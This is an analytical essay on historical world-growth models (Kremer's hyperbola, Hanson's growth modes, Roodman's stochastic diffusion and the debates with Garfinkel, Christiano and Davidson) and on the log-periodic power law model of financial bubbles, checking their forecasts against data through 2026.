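Hanson checked how his models would have performed in 1900, using only data up to that year. The four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

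Growth in the years since provides another check. With the constants in the table, the preferred version has the world economy growing by about 5% a year in 2000 and slightly faster each year after, reaching 2.7 times its 2000 size by 2019. The four exponentials give a factor of about 2.4, and the actual factor was 2. Both forecasts were too high, but far closer than a hyperbola that had already reached infinity.

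### What the ancient figures are made of

All the results so far rely on estimates for periods when nobody counted the world's people or measured its output. Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. From 200 BC, the atlas adds up regional estimates that draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Before that, it relies on archaeology and anthropology.

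The output series are not an independent check. Brad De Long, whose estimates Hanson used, multiplied Kremer's population figures by income per head, which he estimated for early periods from the population growth rate. Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for everything before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. When Kremer's regression, Korotayev's curve and Hanson's modes agree about the first millennium, it is mostly because they rely on the same atlas.

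Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with genetic estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million by roughly 750,000 BC, so his first growth mode rests on very few points. The tests in the source of these estimates only failed to reject exponential growth. Genetic methods also measure the "effective" population, a statistic about inherited diversity that can fall while the number of people rises.

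Other historians' totals differ widely. For 4000 BC, Kremer reproduces totals of 7 million people from the atlas and 86.5 million from a series by Edward Deevey. For the year 1, the totals range from 133 million to 300 million. The growth rates, which the regression depends on, are even less certain. Over the first thousand years AD, population grew by 0.044% a year according to the atlas, but by 0.003% according to the midpoints of John Durand's ranges.

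This is enough to reverse the trend before 1500. In the atlas, growth speeds up from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.061% between the year 1 and 1500. With Durand's midpoints for the year 1 and 1500, growth instead slows from 0.043% to 0.035%.

Kremer has two defences, both partly convincing. Random errors should work against his theory, because an underestimate of population in one period inflates the growth that follows, making small populations appear to grow fast. He also found no sign that McEvedy and Jones had his theory in mind; they seem to have pictured population rising after a major invention and then levelling off. If so, some of the old figures reflect a theory of stepwise growth, and they are no better for testing Hanson's modes than for testing a hyperbola. The finding that hunter-gatherers multiplied extremely slowly would survive almost any revision, since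 even large proportional errors leave their growth rate close to zero.

### Garfinkel's objection and the replies

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued against the hyperbolic model, mainly because the early data are unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. It could equally have been a one-off change from a slow-growing economy to a fast-growing one.

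His statistical point is that Kremer's regression tests the wrong alternative. Kremer rejects a constant growth rate, which hardly anyone defends. But if growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, the same regression would find a B well above zero, although the process has no feedback and no singularity. Hanson's modes show how closely a series of steps can resemble hyperbolic growth. Output doubled about nine times under hunting before the growth rate rose by eight doublings, and about eight times under farming before it rose by seven. A smooth curve through these steps would have a B of about 0.9.

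To test whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, Garfinkel ran the regression on population from 10,000 BC to 1700. The range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes simple hyperbolic growth but not exponential growth. B did not become clearly positive until he included data up to about 1750. Weighting longer intervals more heavily made B positive earlier, but mainly because of one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC.

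Kremer, who found a significant effect well before 1700, also had the hunter-gatherer era in his sample. He notes that population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600. But the same table shows growth of 0.071% a year from 5000 BC to the year 1. Population rose more than thirtyfold over those five millennia, then grew at about the same rate for the next sixteen centuries. With B = 1, it should have grown several times as fast. So the evidence for acceleration before the modern era comes largely from the difference between foragers and farmers, which is also where Hanson places a change of mode.

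Garfinkel also raised a theoretical doubt. Estimating one parameter of Kremer's model from more recent data can remove its hyperbolic growth. Economic historians usually attribute the Industrial Revolution to local conditions. Robert Allen, for example, argues that high wages and cheap coal in Britain made it worth inventing labour-saving machines. China, with about thirty times Britain's population, is usually thought to have made negligible technological progress in the same period.

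In the comments, Roodman, whose own estimate of B for world output is about 0.55, objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B is 1. Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed, which narrows his result because his range for B before 1700 includes 0.3 and 0.4.

Roodman's second objection applies to almost everyone in this literature. Any curve fits any data if the analyst attributes the gaps to error without saying how errors behave. An S-curve that levels off in 1950 could "fit" world population if every later error were allowed to be large and positive. To compare two models, one must state how random shocks arise and then work out which model makes the recorded history more probable. Kremer had at least tested his errors, and Roodman thought that Garfinkel dismissed the regressions too easily.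 Garfinkel agreed that he had never said what would count as confirmation. He doubted that more careful statistics could make up for such poor data, and Roodman was not sure they could either.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that one noisy hyperbola is more parsimonious than three exponentials, which need many more constants. Each added constant spreads the model's probability over more possible histories, so any particular version starts out less probable. He also thought that the three exponentials fit badly after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. Garfinkel replied that a transition spreading unevenly from country to country would not look like a neat sum of exponentials. Crops from the Americas also raised populations across the Old World in this period, an increase that had little to do with any long-run law. This reply has some force, but it makes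 the three-exponential model harder to test, because data from the transition cannot count against a model that lets the transition take any shape.

They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, education, finance and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, unless something explains why all the items changed together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within a few centuries, perhaps because one change set off others, though he admitted that historians' explanations of this are not fully satisfying. Christiano considered a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China to be ordinary noise in a process that had been running for ten thousand years. Kremer's model does not require the most populous country to industrialize first, because inventions spread.

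Christiano provisionally conceded that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, and that nobody knows whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. He also accepted that a sudden change when farming overtook foraging is plausible in principle. Roodman agreed that the accelerations may be best seen as episodes. His model, fitted to output up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Garfinkel claimed only that separate transitions were at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola, not that they were much more likely.

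Christiano, Roodman and Garfinkel still disagree about how much weight a simple formula deserves when the data are inconclusive. Christiano and Roodman give it a good deal of weight. Garfinkel thinks that historians' accounts, and the large differences in growth between modern countries of similar size, count for at least as much. Christiano expected Roodman's model to beat a set of exponentials if both had equally realistic noise, but nobody in the exchange ran the comparison.

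The dispute matters less for forecasts than one might expect. Roodman pointed out that a sequence of ever-faster modes also leads to a singularity. If each mode lasts nine doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last 18 weeks, the next about 30 hours and the one after that 18 minutes. Infinitely many modes would then fit into little more than 18 weeks. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, extrapolating from separate modes would probably also give a good chance of explosive growth this century, though this is a weaker basis for the forecast than a continuous trend.

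A hyperbola with B above zero implies further acceleration, whereas Hanson's modes imply it only if there is another transition. There have been only two, which is a weak basis for predicting a third. Garfinkel still thought that this record could naturally be read as implying a more than 50% chance of at least one more, depending on the starting assumptions. But this is the chance that growth will jump again at some point, and it doesn't give a date for a singularity.

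## A model of world output with random shocks built in

Roodman's complaint that curve fits leave their errors unexplained also applies to regressions, and he tries to fix the problem in his own model. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a stochastic diffusion. In this kind of equation, random shocks occur at every instant and affect later growth. The preferred version gives even odds that output becomes infinite by 2047. The data end in 2019, so the forecast can now be compared with almost seven years of later growth.

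The model is meant as an "outside view", a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before. The inside view, which starts from the details of the present case, is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. Roodman wanted to compare that forecast with twelve thousand years of history, during which the growth rate changed a great deal.

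### Why adding an error to the curve is inconsistent

Regressions such as Kremer's add an independent error to the growth they predict for each interval. But in a process with feedback, a shock also changes the growth that follows it.

Suppose output starts at 1, B is 1, and growth over the first five years is 20% without shocks. Growth over the next five years is then 24%. If good luck adds 10 percentage points in the first five years, output reaches 1.3 instead of 1.2, and growth in the next five years rises to 26%. The ten-year error therefore contains the original shock plus the extra growth it caused. If five-year errors are independent draws from one distribution, ten-year errors must follow a more complicated one. Yet the regression assumes the same simple form for intervals of every length, and Kremer's intervals range from a decade to many millennia.

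Over a long interval, the luckiest histories reach far higher output than the others, so the true distribution of outcomes has a long upper tail. A regression with ordinary errors leaves out this tail. Roodman solves this by letting the time step shrink towards zero, so that the same rule generates growth over a day, a decade or a millennium.

### The equation and its boundary at infinity

The model for world output Y is

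dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is reinvestment, and on its own it gives the ordinary hyperbolic model. If δ is negative, the second term is depreciation, which happens because tools wear out, people die and societies lose skills. The third term is the shock, where dW is a tiny step of a random walk whose variance after t years is t, and σ sets the size of the steps.

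Dividing the equation by Y gives the growth rate, which averages s·Y^B + δ and has shocks proportional to Y^(B/2). With B at 0.55, each doubling of output raises average growth by 46% and the typical shock by 21%. Roodman chose this form for the shock because it makes the equation solvable. But B then controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and he warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been.

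The solution uses the change of variable X = Y^(−B). In the model without shocks, this quantity falls at a constant speed and reaches zero at the singularity. With shocks, the rules of stochastic calculus give

dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2. The last part of c appears because Y^(−B) is a curved function of Y, so upward and downward shocks of equal size do not cancel. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and in finance it is known as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model. It has an exact formula for the probability of every later value of X given the present one, so Roodman could fit the model by maximum likelihood without simulating it.

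By Roodman's estimates, if X is rescaled to 100 in 2019, it falls by about 3.5 a year on average, and the typical random movement in a year is about 5.5. The shocks shrink as X does. Depreciation pushes X upwards, but it matters only for a tiny economy. It cancels reinvestment when annual output is about $69 million, less than a twentieth of Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE.

Output is infinite when X = 0, so the model needs a rule for what happens when a path reaches zero. An absorbing boundary keeps the path there, so output stays infinite, while a reflecting boundary sends it back up, so output immediately becomes finite again. Roodman fitted both versions, and the recorded history was more probable under the absorbing one for every series he tried. But the estimates of c are negative, which means X is still being pushed downwards when it reaches zero. A reflecting boundary makes little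 sense in that case, so the better fit of the absorbing version is not independent evidence that explosions are permanent.

### Data and estimates

The main series has 36 values, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Each is population multiplied by income per head. The population figures before 1500 come from the atlas that Kremer used. Income per head comes from Maddison for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and for 10,000 BCE it is a subsistence level of $400 a year. For the dates between, Roodman assumed that income moved with population. This assumption makes income per head fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised it in Europe. The oldest observations get about a third of the weight of modern ones.

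To test the method, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories (1,000 according to a footnote) from the fitted model, all with a true B of 0.552, and estimated B from each. The maximum likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Least squares, the method used in Kremer's regressions, gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.136 and an average 0.019 too high. Roodman acknowledges that maximum likelihood was bound to do better because the artificial histories followed the diffusion exactly. The test therefore measures how much precision the method gains if the model is right.

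Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the real series. The last column, calculated from his estimates, gives the average growth rate that each fit implies for an economy as large as the world's in 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 7.1% |
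| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4.4% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 8.5% |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5.0% |

World output grew by 2.9% in 2019, so all four versions overestimate it. Roodman prefers ten-year steps because yearly figures contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which would make the model's estimate of the feedback too low. That is reasonable, but using ten-year steps makes the predicted explosion about two decades earlier, and the versions with yearly data are closer to recent growth.

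The standard error of 8 years applies only to the median. Even if the preferred estimates were exactly right, the shocks would make the explosion date vary. About 90% of simulated histories starting from 2019 explode between 2039 and 2059. The chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69, because the world economy is now about a million times larger than the level at which depreciation would dominate. This figure does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

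Starting the same model in 10,000 BCE gives a median explosion year of 1527, but in one set of twenty simulated histories, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. With the longest series, which starts in 1 million BCE and uses yearly data after 1950, the model gives a 98% chance that the human economy never takes off. Roodman suggests that either humanity was lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to write the paper, or the model is missing something important. He thinks the model is certainly incomplete, and that the same parameters may not apply before and after the evolution of language.

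The date doesn't depend much on the overall level of the ancient figures. Dividing the oldest values by 2.7, with smaller reductions for later ones, moves the median to 2050, and multiplying them instead moves it to 2043. Each adjustment shifts the values in one direction, so neither tests the effect of errors that differ from one century to the next, which can create or remove acceleration before 1500.

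### Population and income per head

Fitted to world population, the model gives an exponent of 0.56, almost the same as for output and about half of what Kremer found by least squares. The median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The later date reflects the slowdown in population growth. The model cannot represent people choosing smaller families, so it can only treat the slowdown as a run of negative shocks, after which growth should speed up again.

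The model fails more badly on income per head. B is estimated at 1.70 for the world and 0.94 for France, which Roodman uses as a stand-in for the most advanced economies. With these estimates, a typical history in the model that starts in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. Actual income barely moved for thousands of years and then rose very quickly. The model can reproduce the rise only with feedback so strong that such a long stagnation becomes improbable.

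Roodman considers the model less suitable for income per head, which depends on two quantities that interact. A single equation cannot show population growth cancelling gains in income, as happens in Kremer's model. The failure still matters for the forecast of total output, because most growth in rich countries now comes from income per head.

### What the residuals show

Roodman emphasizes that recorded output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. This is weak evidence for the model because he fitted the parameters to the same series. The simulated histories also differ by millennia in when they take off, and it is not hard for recorded output to stay near the middle of such a wide range.

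A likelihood ratio test also firmly rejects exponential growth. But hardly anyone believes that the growth rate was constant over the whole period, an objection Garfinkel also made to Kremer. Roodman did not run the same test against Hanson's growth modes or a single jump in the growth rate.

A stricter check computes each observation's percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern over time. In the preferred version, they pass the test for even spread (p = 0.49), though Roodman notes that the sample may be too small to reveal a problem. With yearly data, they fail it. All four versions fail the test for patterns over time, with p-values of 0.007 or less.

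When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, recorded output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile when the model is fitted only to earlier data. In the full fit, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 onwards. The table shows why by comparing recorded growth in each period with the average growth rate that the preferred estimates imply given output at the start of the period.

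| Period | Recorded growth per year | Model, at start of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The model's growth rate more than tripled, while the actual rate fell by about a quarter. Output was ahead of the model for decades, so its level in 2019 looks unremarkable even though it was growing at well under half the model's rate.

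The forecast date has accordingly moved later. When Roodman ended the same series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the data to 2019 moved it to 2047, which was still 28 years away, compared with 31 years in the earlier forecast. A smooth hyperbola with the exponent estimated from the shorter series (0.595) and a singularity in 2031 would have grown almost fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled. With De Long's older output series, also ending in 2000, the median explosion year was 2022, which has already passed.

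### Growth since 2019

On the preferred estimates, the median forecast is that output in 2026 will be about 1.7 times its 2019 level and growing by about 9.5% a year. The growth rates published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which Roodman used for the last years of his series, are much lower. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives 3.3% for 2024, and its *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2026* (2026) estimates 3.3% for 2025. Its July forecast for 2026 was 3.0%, according to the Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026), with war in the Middle East slowing growth and demand for artificial intelligence partly offsetting the slowdown.

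If world output had kept growing after 2019 at its 2000–2019 average of 3.7% a year, it would be 1.29 times its 2019 level in 2026. The true figure is lower, probably a little over 1.2, because the pandemic shrank the world economy in 2020. Growth has therefore been slower than in the previous two decades, whereas the model predicted that it would speed up.

This result is only weak evidence against the model, because the model's shocks are so large that output would have grown as little in about one in seven simulated histories. Restarting the model from the 2026 level of output, with its estimates unchanged, moves the median explosion year only to about 2051. Re-estimating the model would probably move it later.

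But the size of the shocks is a problem. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, the preferred estimates imply a typical yearly shock of 10 percentage points. In Roodman's data, yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019. With 10-point shocks, growth of 3.3%, 3.3% and a forecast 3.0% in three successive years would be a remarkable coincidence. The model can accommodate slow growth because it allows almost any growth rate over a few years, but it doesn't capture how steady the modern world economy has been.

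### Davidson's assessment

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, examined whether the long-run pattern could be trusted as a forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post written during work on that report, says that Roodman's model makes such growth as likely as not by 2043. Standard extrapolations instead put growth at about 3% a year or less.

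The two kinds of forecast rely on different stretches of history. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took thousands of years and the second took about five hundred, so if the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. But income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Davidson would give more weight to the recent trend when forecasting the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight to the long trend for more distant dates.

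He attributes the conflict to the demographic transition, which he says broke the feedback loop between ideas, output and population. From about 1880, additional output no longer led to more people. It could still increase capital and technology, but these two feedbacks alone did not produce accelerating growth. Growth in advanced economies became roughly steady, with a growing number of researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

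If this is right, a single value of B fitted to twelve thousand years mixes two processes, and extrapolating from it to 2047 assumes that the earlier one still operates. The explanation fits the residuals since 1960 and the failure of growth to accelerate since 2019, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Davidson argues that AI able to replace human workers could restore the loop, because output could then be spent on more AI systems, as it once supported more people. The date of the explosion would depend on when that happened, which can't be inferred from the output series.

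Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought there was a 90% chance that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the respondents saw growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and nobody asked them directly about explosive growth. He concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is highly plausible too.

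*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* derives dates for transformative AI from the model's median path, but advises against using them as forecasts because the model leaves out more specific evidence. The post says the model should instead be used to answer claims that such a transformation would be unprecedented or contrary to historical trends. This seems right, because the long record shows that growth rates have changed enormously, even if the fitted equation gives the wrong date for the next change.

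### Steady growth as an assumption

The best reason to doubt the model seems to be that advanced economies grow at a steady rate. Roodman accepts that they do, but says economists have no theory of steady growth as simple as the theory of acceleration.

In the standard model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, the economy produces output from labour, capital and technology. Some output is invested in new capital, but each extra machine adds less than the last, so capital alone cannot sustain growth. Output eventually grows at a constant rate because the model assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside it. Taken literally, the assumption also means that rich and poor societies improve their technology equally fast.

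If output can also pay for technology and people, steady growth almost never occurs. It requires B to be exactly zero when there is a single variable, and the returns to all inputs to balance just as exactly when there are several. Otherwise each input eventually explodes or decays.

Roodman illustrates this with two runs of a simulated economy whose four inputs are technology, capital, population and skills. In the first run, all the inputs except population start at 0.03117, and the economy explodes around 1800. In the second, they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, and the economy decays.

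Growth can still explode even if ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman's B of 0.55 implies that a given investment has added about the same amount of technology throughout history. From US data for 1930 to 2015, he calculates a much more pessimistic figure, with each 1% improvement in technology cutting the yield of research spending by 3%. His formula converts this to a B of about 0.15, which still implies a singularity, though at 3% growth it would be more than two centuries away.

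This argument depends on population responding to output, and Davidson thinks it no longer does. If population no longer rises with output, steady growth in the number of researchers can produce steady economic growth. Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at a roughly constant rate. However, the number of researchers grew much faster than the population for much of that time. Since the share of people doing research cannot rise forever, this defence of steady growth also implies that growth will eventually slow. The main alternative to Roodman's explosion may therefore be a slowdown rather than another century of 2% growth.

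### One variable and a finite planet

Reducing the whole economy to one number leaves out most of what economists would use to explain the Industrial Revolution. Roodman defends this simplification with a mathematical argument. As an economy with many inputs approaches a singularity, all the inputs that explode do so at the same moment, and each behaves increasingly like a one-variable hyperbola with a shared exponent. This justifies the simple model near a singularity, but gives less support for fitting it to ancient and medieval data, from periods when the economy was far from a singularity, or to a period in which population has stopped responding to income.

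A more obvious objection is that output cannot be infinite, because the economy runs on a finite flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Roodman agrees, and adds that his equations hold investment rates fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour during a growth explosion. But neither point determines how large output could become before the limit mattered. A forecast that growth will reach 30% a year could be correct even if output never becomes infinite.

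To see what a limit might do, he added natural resources to the simulated economy. They renew by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up. At first the growing stock of resources brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. As output begins to explode, it exhausts the resources, and production collapses to zero. Output in this kind of model therefore need not reach infinity, even if the economy is accelerating.

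Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable. He thinks it probably won't keep growing at a constant rate, and might expand enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. This reading is easier to believe than a singularity in 2047 but much harder to test, because almost any future except steady growth would fit it. The estimates support only the expansion, not the collapse, since the fitted model, starting from 2019, gives practically no chance of anything but an explosion. The possibility of collapse comes from the resource simulation, whose parameters Roodman chose for illustration rather than estimated from history.

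## How the log-periodic model describes a price bubble

Financial markets produce many accelerations that begin and end within a few years, whereas world economic history offers only a handful. In the best-known model of these market accelerations, the log-periodic power law (LPPL), a price accelerates towards a critical date t_c while oscillating faster and faster. Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette developed the model for stock market crashes, and Johansen and Sornette later applied the same form to world population.

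The model also makes it possible to define a bubble without measuring an asset's fundamental value, the price its future earnings justify. Economists usually define a bubble as a price well above fundamental value, but nobody can measure that value well, and an exponentially rising price could reflect either a bubble or exponentially rising earnings. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, instead define a bubble as a temporary period of faster-than-exponential growth. This definition works as long as earnings prospects don't accelerate too.

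### From crash risk to price

In *Crashes as Critical Points*, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette start from a simple market. The asset pays no dividends, so its fundamental value is zero and any positive price is a bubble. Some traders are rational and know the risk of a crash. The others, "noise traders", copy the people around them.

The crash hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens in the next instant, given that it has not happened yet. A crash cuts the price by a fixed fraction κ. Rational traders will hold the asset only if they don't expect to lose on average, and they will bid the price up if they expect to gain. The expected change must therefore be zero, which means that growth before the crash, μ, exactly offsets the expected loss:

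μ(t) = κ·h(t)

If a crash would cut the price by 25% and the risk of a crash is 4% a month, the price must rise by 1% a month. If the risk is 20% a month, the price must rise by 5% a month.

K. Ilinski objected that people buy into a bubble because they expect the price to rise, whereas the model assumes they expect a zero return. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit, in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, reply that the zero is an average over the cases with and without a crash. Holders see the price rise as long as no crash has come. This answers the objection, but the mechanism is unusual. The risk of a crash rises first and the price follows, whereas in most accounts of bubbles a rising price draws in buyers who push it up further.

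The next step is to explain why the risk accelerates. In the simplest version, imitation makes the hazard feed on itself:

dh/dt = C·h^δ

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with h as the growing quantity and δ − 1 as the feedback exponent. Johansen and colleagues interpret δ − 1 as the number of other traders who influence a typical trader. The solution, with k a constant, is

h(t) = k·(t_c − t)^(m−1), where m = 1 − 1/(δ − 1)

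Since κ·h is the slope of the log price, integrating it gives

ln p(t) = a + b·(t_c − t)^m, where b = −κ·k/m

If more than one other trader influences each trader, m lies between 0 and 1, and the price stays finite at t_c while its slope becomes infinite. For example, if m is 0.5, b is −0.5 with time in years, and the price at t_c is 100, then a year earlier the price is 61 and growing at 25% a year. Three months before t_c it is 78 and growing at 50% a year, and less than four days before, it is 95 and growing at 250% a year. The growth rate doubles when the remaining time falls to a quarter, whereas on a population hyperbola it would quadruple. This slower increase in the growth rate keeps the total rise finite.

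The theory requires the final price to be finite. From the equations above, the chance of getting from a price p to the final price p_c without a crash is (p/p_c)^(1/κ). If p_c were infinite, a crash before t_c would be certain, and Johansen and colleagues argue that rational traders would anticipate it and the bubble could not form. They also try a version in which the hazard rises with the price, but it produces an ordinary hyperbola with an infinite final price, which again makes a crash certain.

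The most probable date for a crash is t_c, but the crash may come earlier or not at all. Rational traders in the model all know t_c but cannot profit from it, because the rise in price exactly compensates them for the risk of a crash. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, estimate that about a third of bubbles end without a crash. For large bubbles, this estimate is hard to reconcile with the basic model. If the price doubles and a crash would cut it by 25%, the chance of reaching t_c without a crash is only 6%. For that chance to be a third, a crash would have to cut the price by 63%.

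The model covers only bubbles that build up inside the market. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) stress in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that the model cannot describe a crash that follows unexpected outside news.

### How imitation is supposed to raise the risk

Johansen and colleagues also model imitation in more detail. They place traders on a grid, where each one buys or sells depending on what its four neighbours are doing and on a private random signal. Physicists use the same model for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. When imitation is weak, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As imitation approaches a critical strength, large groups of traders come to agree, and the market's sensitivity to a small push goes to infinity as a power law.

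To derive a price from this, Johansen and his colleagues assume that imitation strengthens smoothly over time and that the crash hazard behaves like the sensitivity. They don't explain why imitation should strengthen, and say they don't know what drives it. *Micro-foundation using percolation theory of the finite-time singular behavior of the crash* (2016), a later attempt to fill part of this gap, calls the original model's power-law hazard a postulate.

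The model simplifies the rational side of the market just as much. *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* repeats the criticism that the model has a single rational trader, who is indifferent to risk. According to Johansen and colleagues, risk aversion would only make traders act as if the hazard were a fixed multiple of its true value, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. But if traders become more or less afraid as the bubble grows, the multiple changes, and so does the shape of the curve.

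### Where the oscillations come from

A power law on its own is very hard to distinguish from exponential growth over a few years of noisy prices, as Johansen and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore rely on a formula with oscillations:

ln p(t) = a + b(t_c − t)^m + c(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

The theoretical reason for the cosine is *discrete scale invariance*. When the remaining time shrinks by any factor, a pure power law changes only by a constant multiple. If this holds only for one factor λ and its powers, the power law can also include a wave that repeats each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of λ. The simplest such wave is a cosine of ω ln(t_c − t), for which λ = exp(2π/ω).

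A preferred factor could come from a hierarchy of traders. Johansen and his colleagues start with two linked traders and replace the link with a diamond, which has four links and adds two traders. They then replace each of those links with another diamond, and so on. After ten rounds there are about 700,000 traders. Most have two neighbours, while the original two have 1,024 each. On this network, the exponent in the power law can be a complex number, and its imaginary part produces the cosine. They claim only that real traders range in size from individuals to pension funds, not that markets have such a strict structure.

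Yan and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which trend followers push the price away from its value, value investors pull it back, and delays between analysis and trading make it overshoot. This could produce oscillations, but it is less clear why the oscillations should speed up by a constant factor.

If ω is 9.06, λ is 2, and successive peaks of the wave might come 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before t_c. An analyst who has seen peaks in months 0, 16 and 24 can calculate t_c. The gaps were 16 and 8 months, so the remaining gaps should be 4, 2, 1 and so on. These add up to 8 months, which puts t_c in month 32. This makes the oscillations attractive for forecasting, but the method magnifies errors. If noise moves the third peak to month 25, the calculated t_c moves to between months 36 and 37.

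The theory also limits how large the waves can be. A hazard rate cannot be negative, so the expected price cannot fall before the crash. This requires

|c|·√(m² + ω²) ≤ m·|b|

With m at 0.5 and ω at 9.06, c can be at most 5.5% of b. The "peaks" are then peaks only relative to the trend, and the expected price rises more slowly between them but does not fall. Random shocks can still make the actual price fall for a while.

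Many published fits break this rule, including Johansen and colleagues' fit to Wall Street prices before the 1987 crash. Its values of m, ω and b allow a c of up to about 7, but the fitted value is 12.2. Two other researchers made this criticism, and Sornette and colleagues find it convincing. Sornette and colleagues suggest that some bubbles may not obey the condition that expected gains are zero. If so, the curve can still describe those bubbles, but its derivation no longer applies to them, because it uses the zero-gain condition to link crash risk to price.

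### The seven parameters

The ranges in the table come mainly from Filimonov and Sornette, who took them partly from the theory and partly from past bubbles.

| Parameter | What it does | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| t_c | Most probable end of the bubble | After the last price in the data |
| m | Sets how late the acceleration comes | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ω | Sets the ratio between successive cycles | 6 to 13 (λ from 2.8 to 1.6) |
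| φ | Shifts the wave along the time axis | 0 to 2π |
| a | Log price at t_c | Above 0 |
| b | Sets the size of the overall rise | Below 0 |
| c | Sets the size of the oscillations | Between −1 and 1 |

The range for m includes very different curves. Without the oscillations, less than 1% of the final year's rise in log price happens on the last trading day when m = 0.9, compared with 58% when m = 0.1. If m were above 1, growth would slow down, and if m were negative, the price would become infinite. When b is above zero, the formula describes a "negative bubble", in which the price falls faster and faster until it rebounds.

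The limits on ω are meant to exclude waves so fast that they fit random noise or so slow that they become part of the trend. Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, call the lower limit of 6 rather strong, since Sornette had found an average of 6.36 in past bubbles, with a standard deviation of 1.56. If the values were normally distributed, the limit would exclude about four in ten of those bubbles. The limit on c, however, is too loose. Filimonov and Sornette intend it to keep the hazard positive, but the inequality above is usually much stricter.

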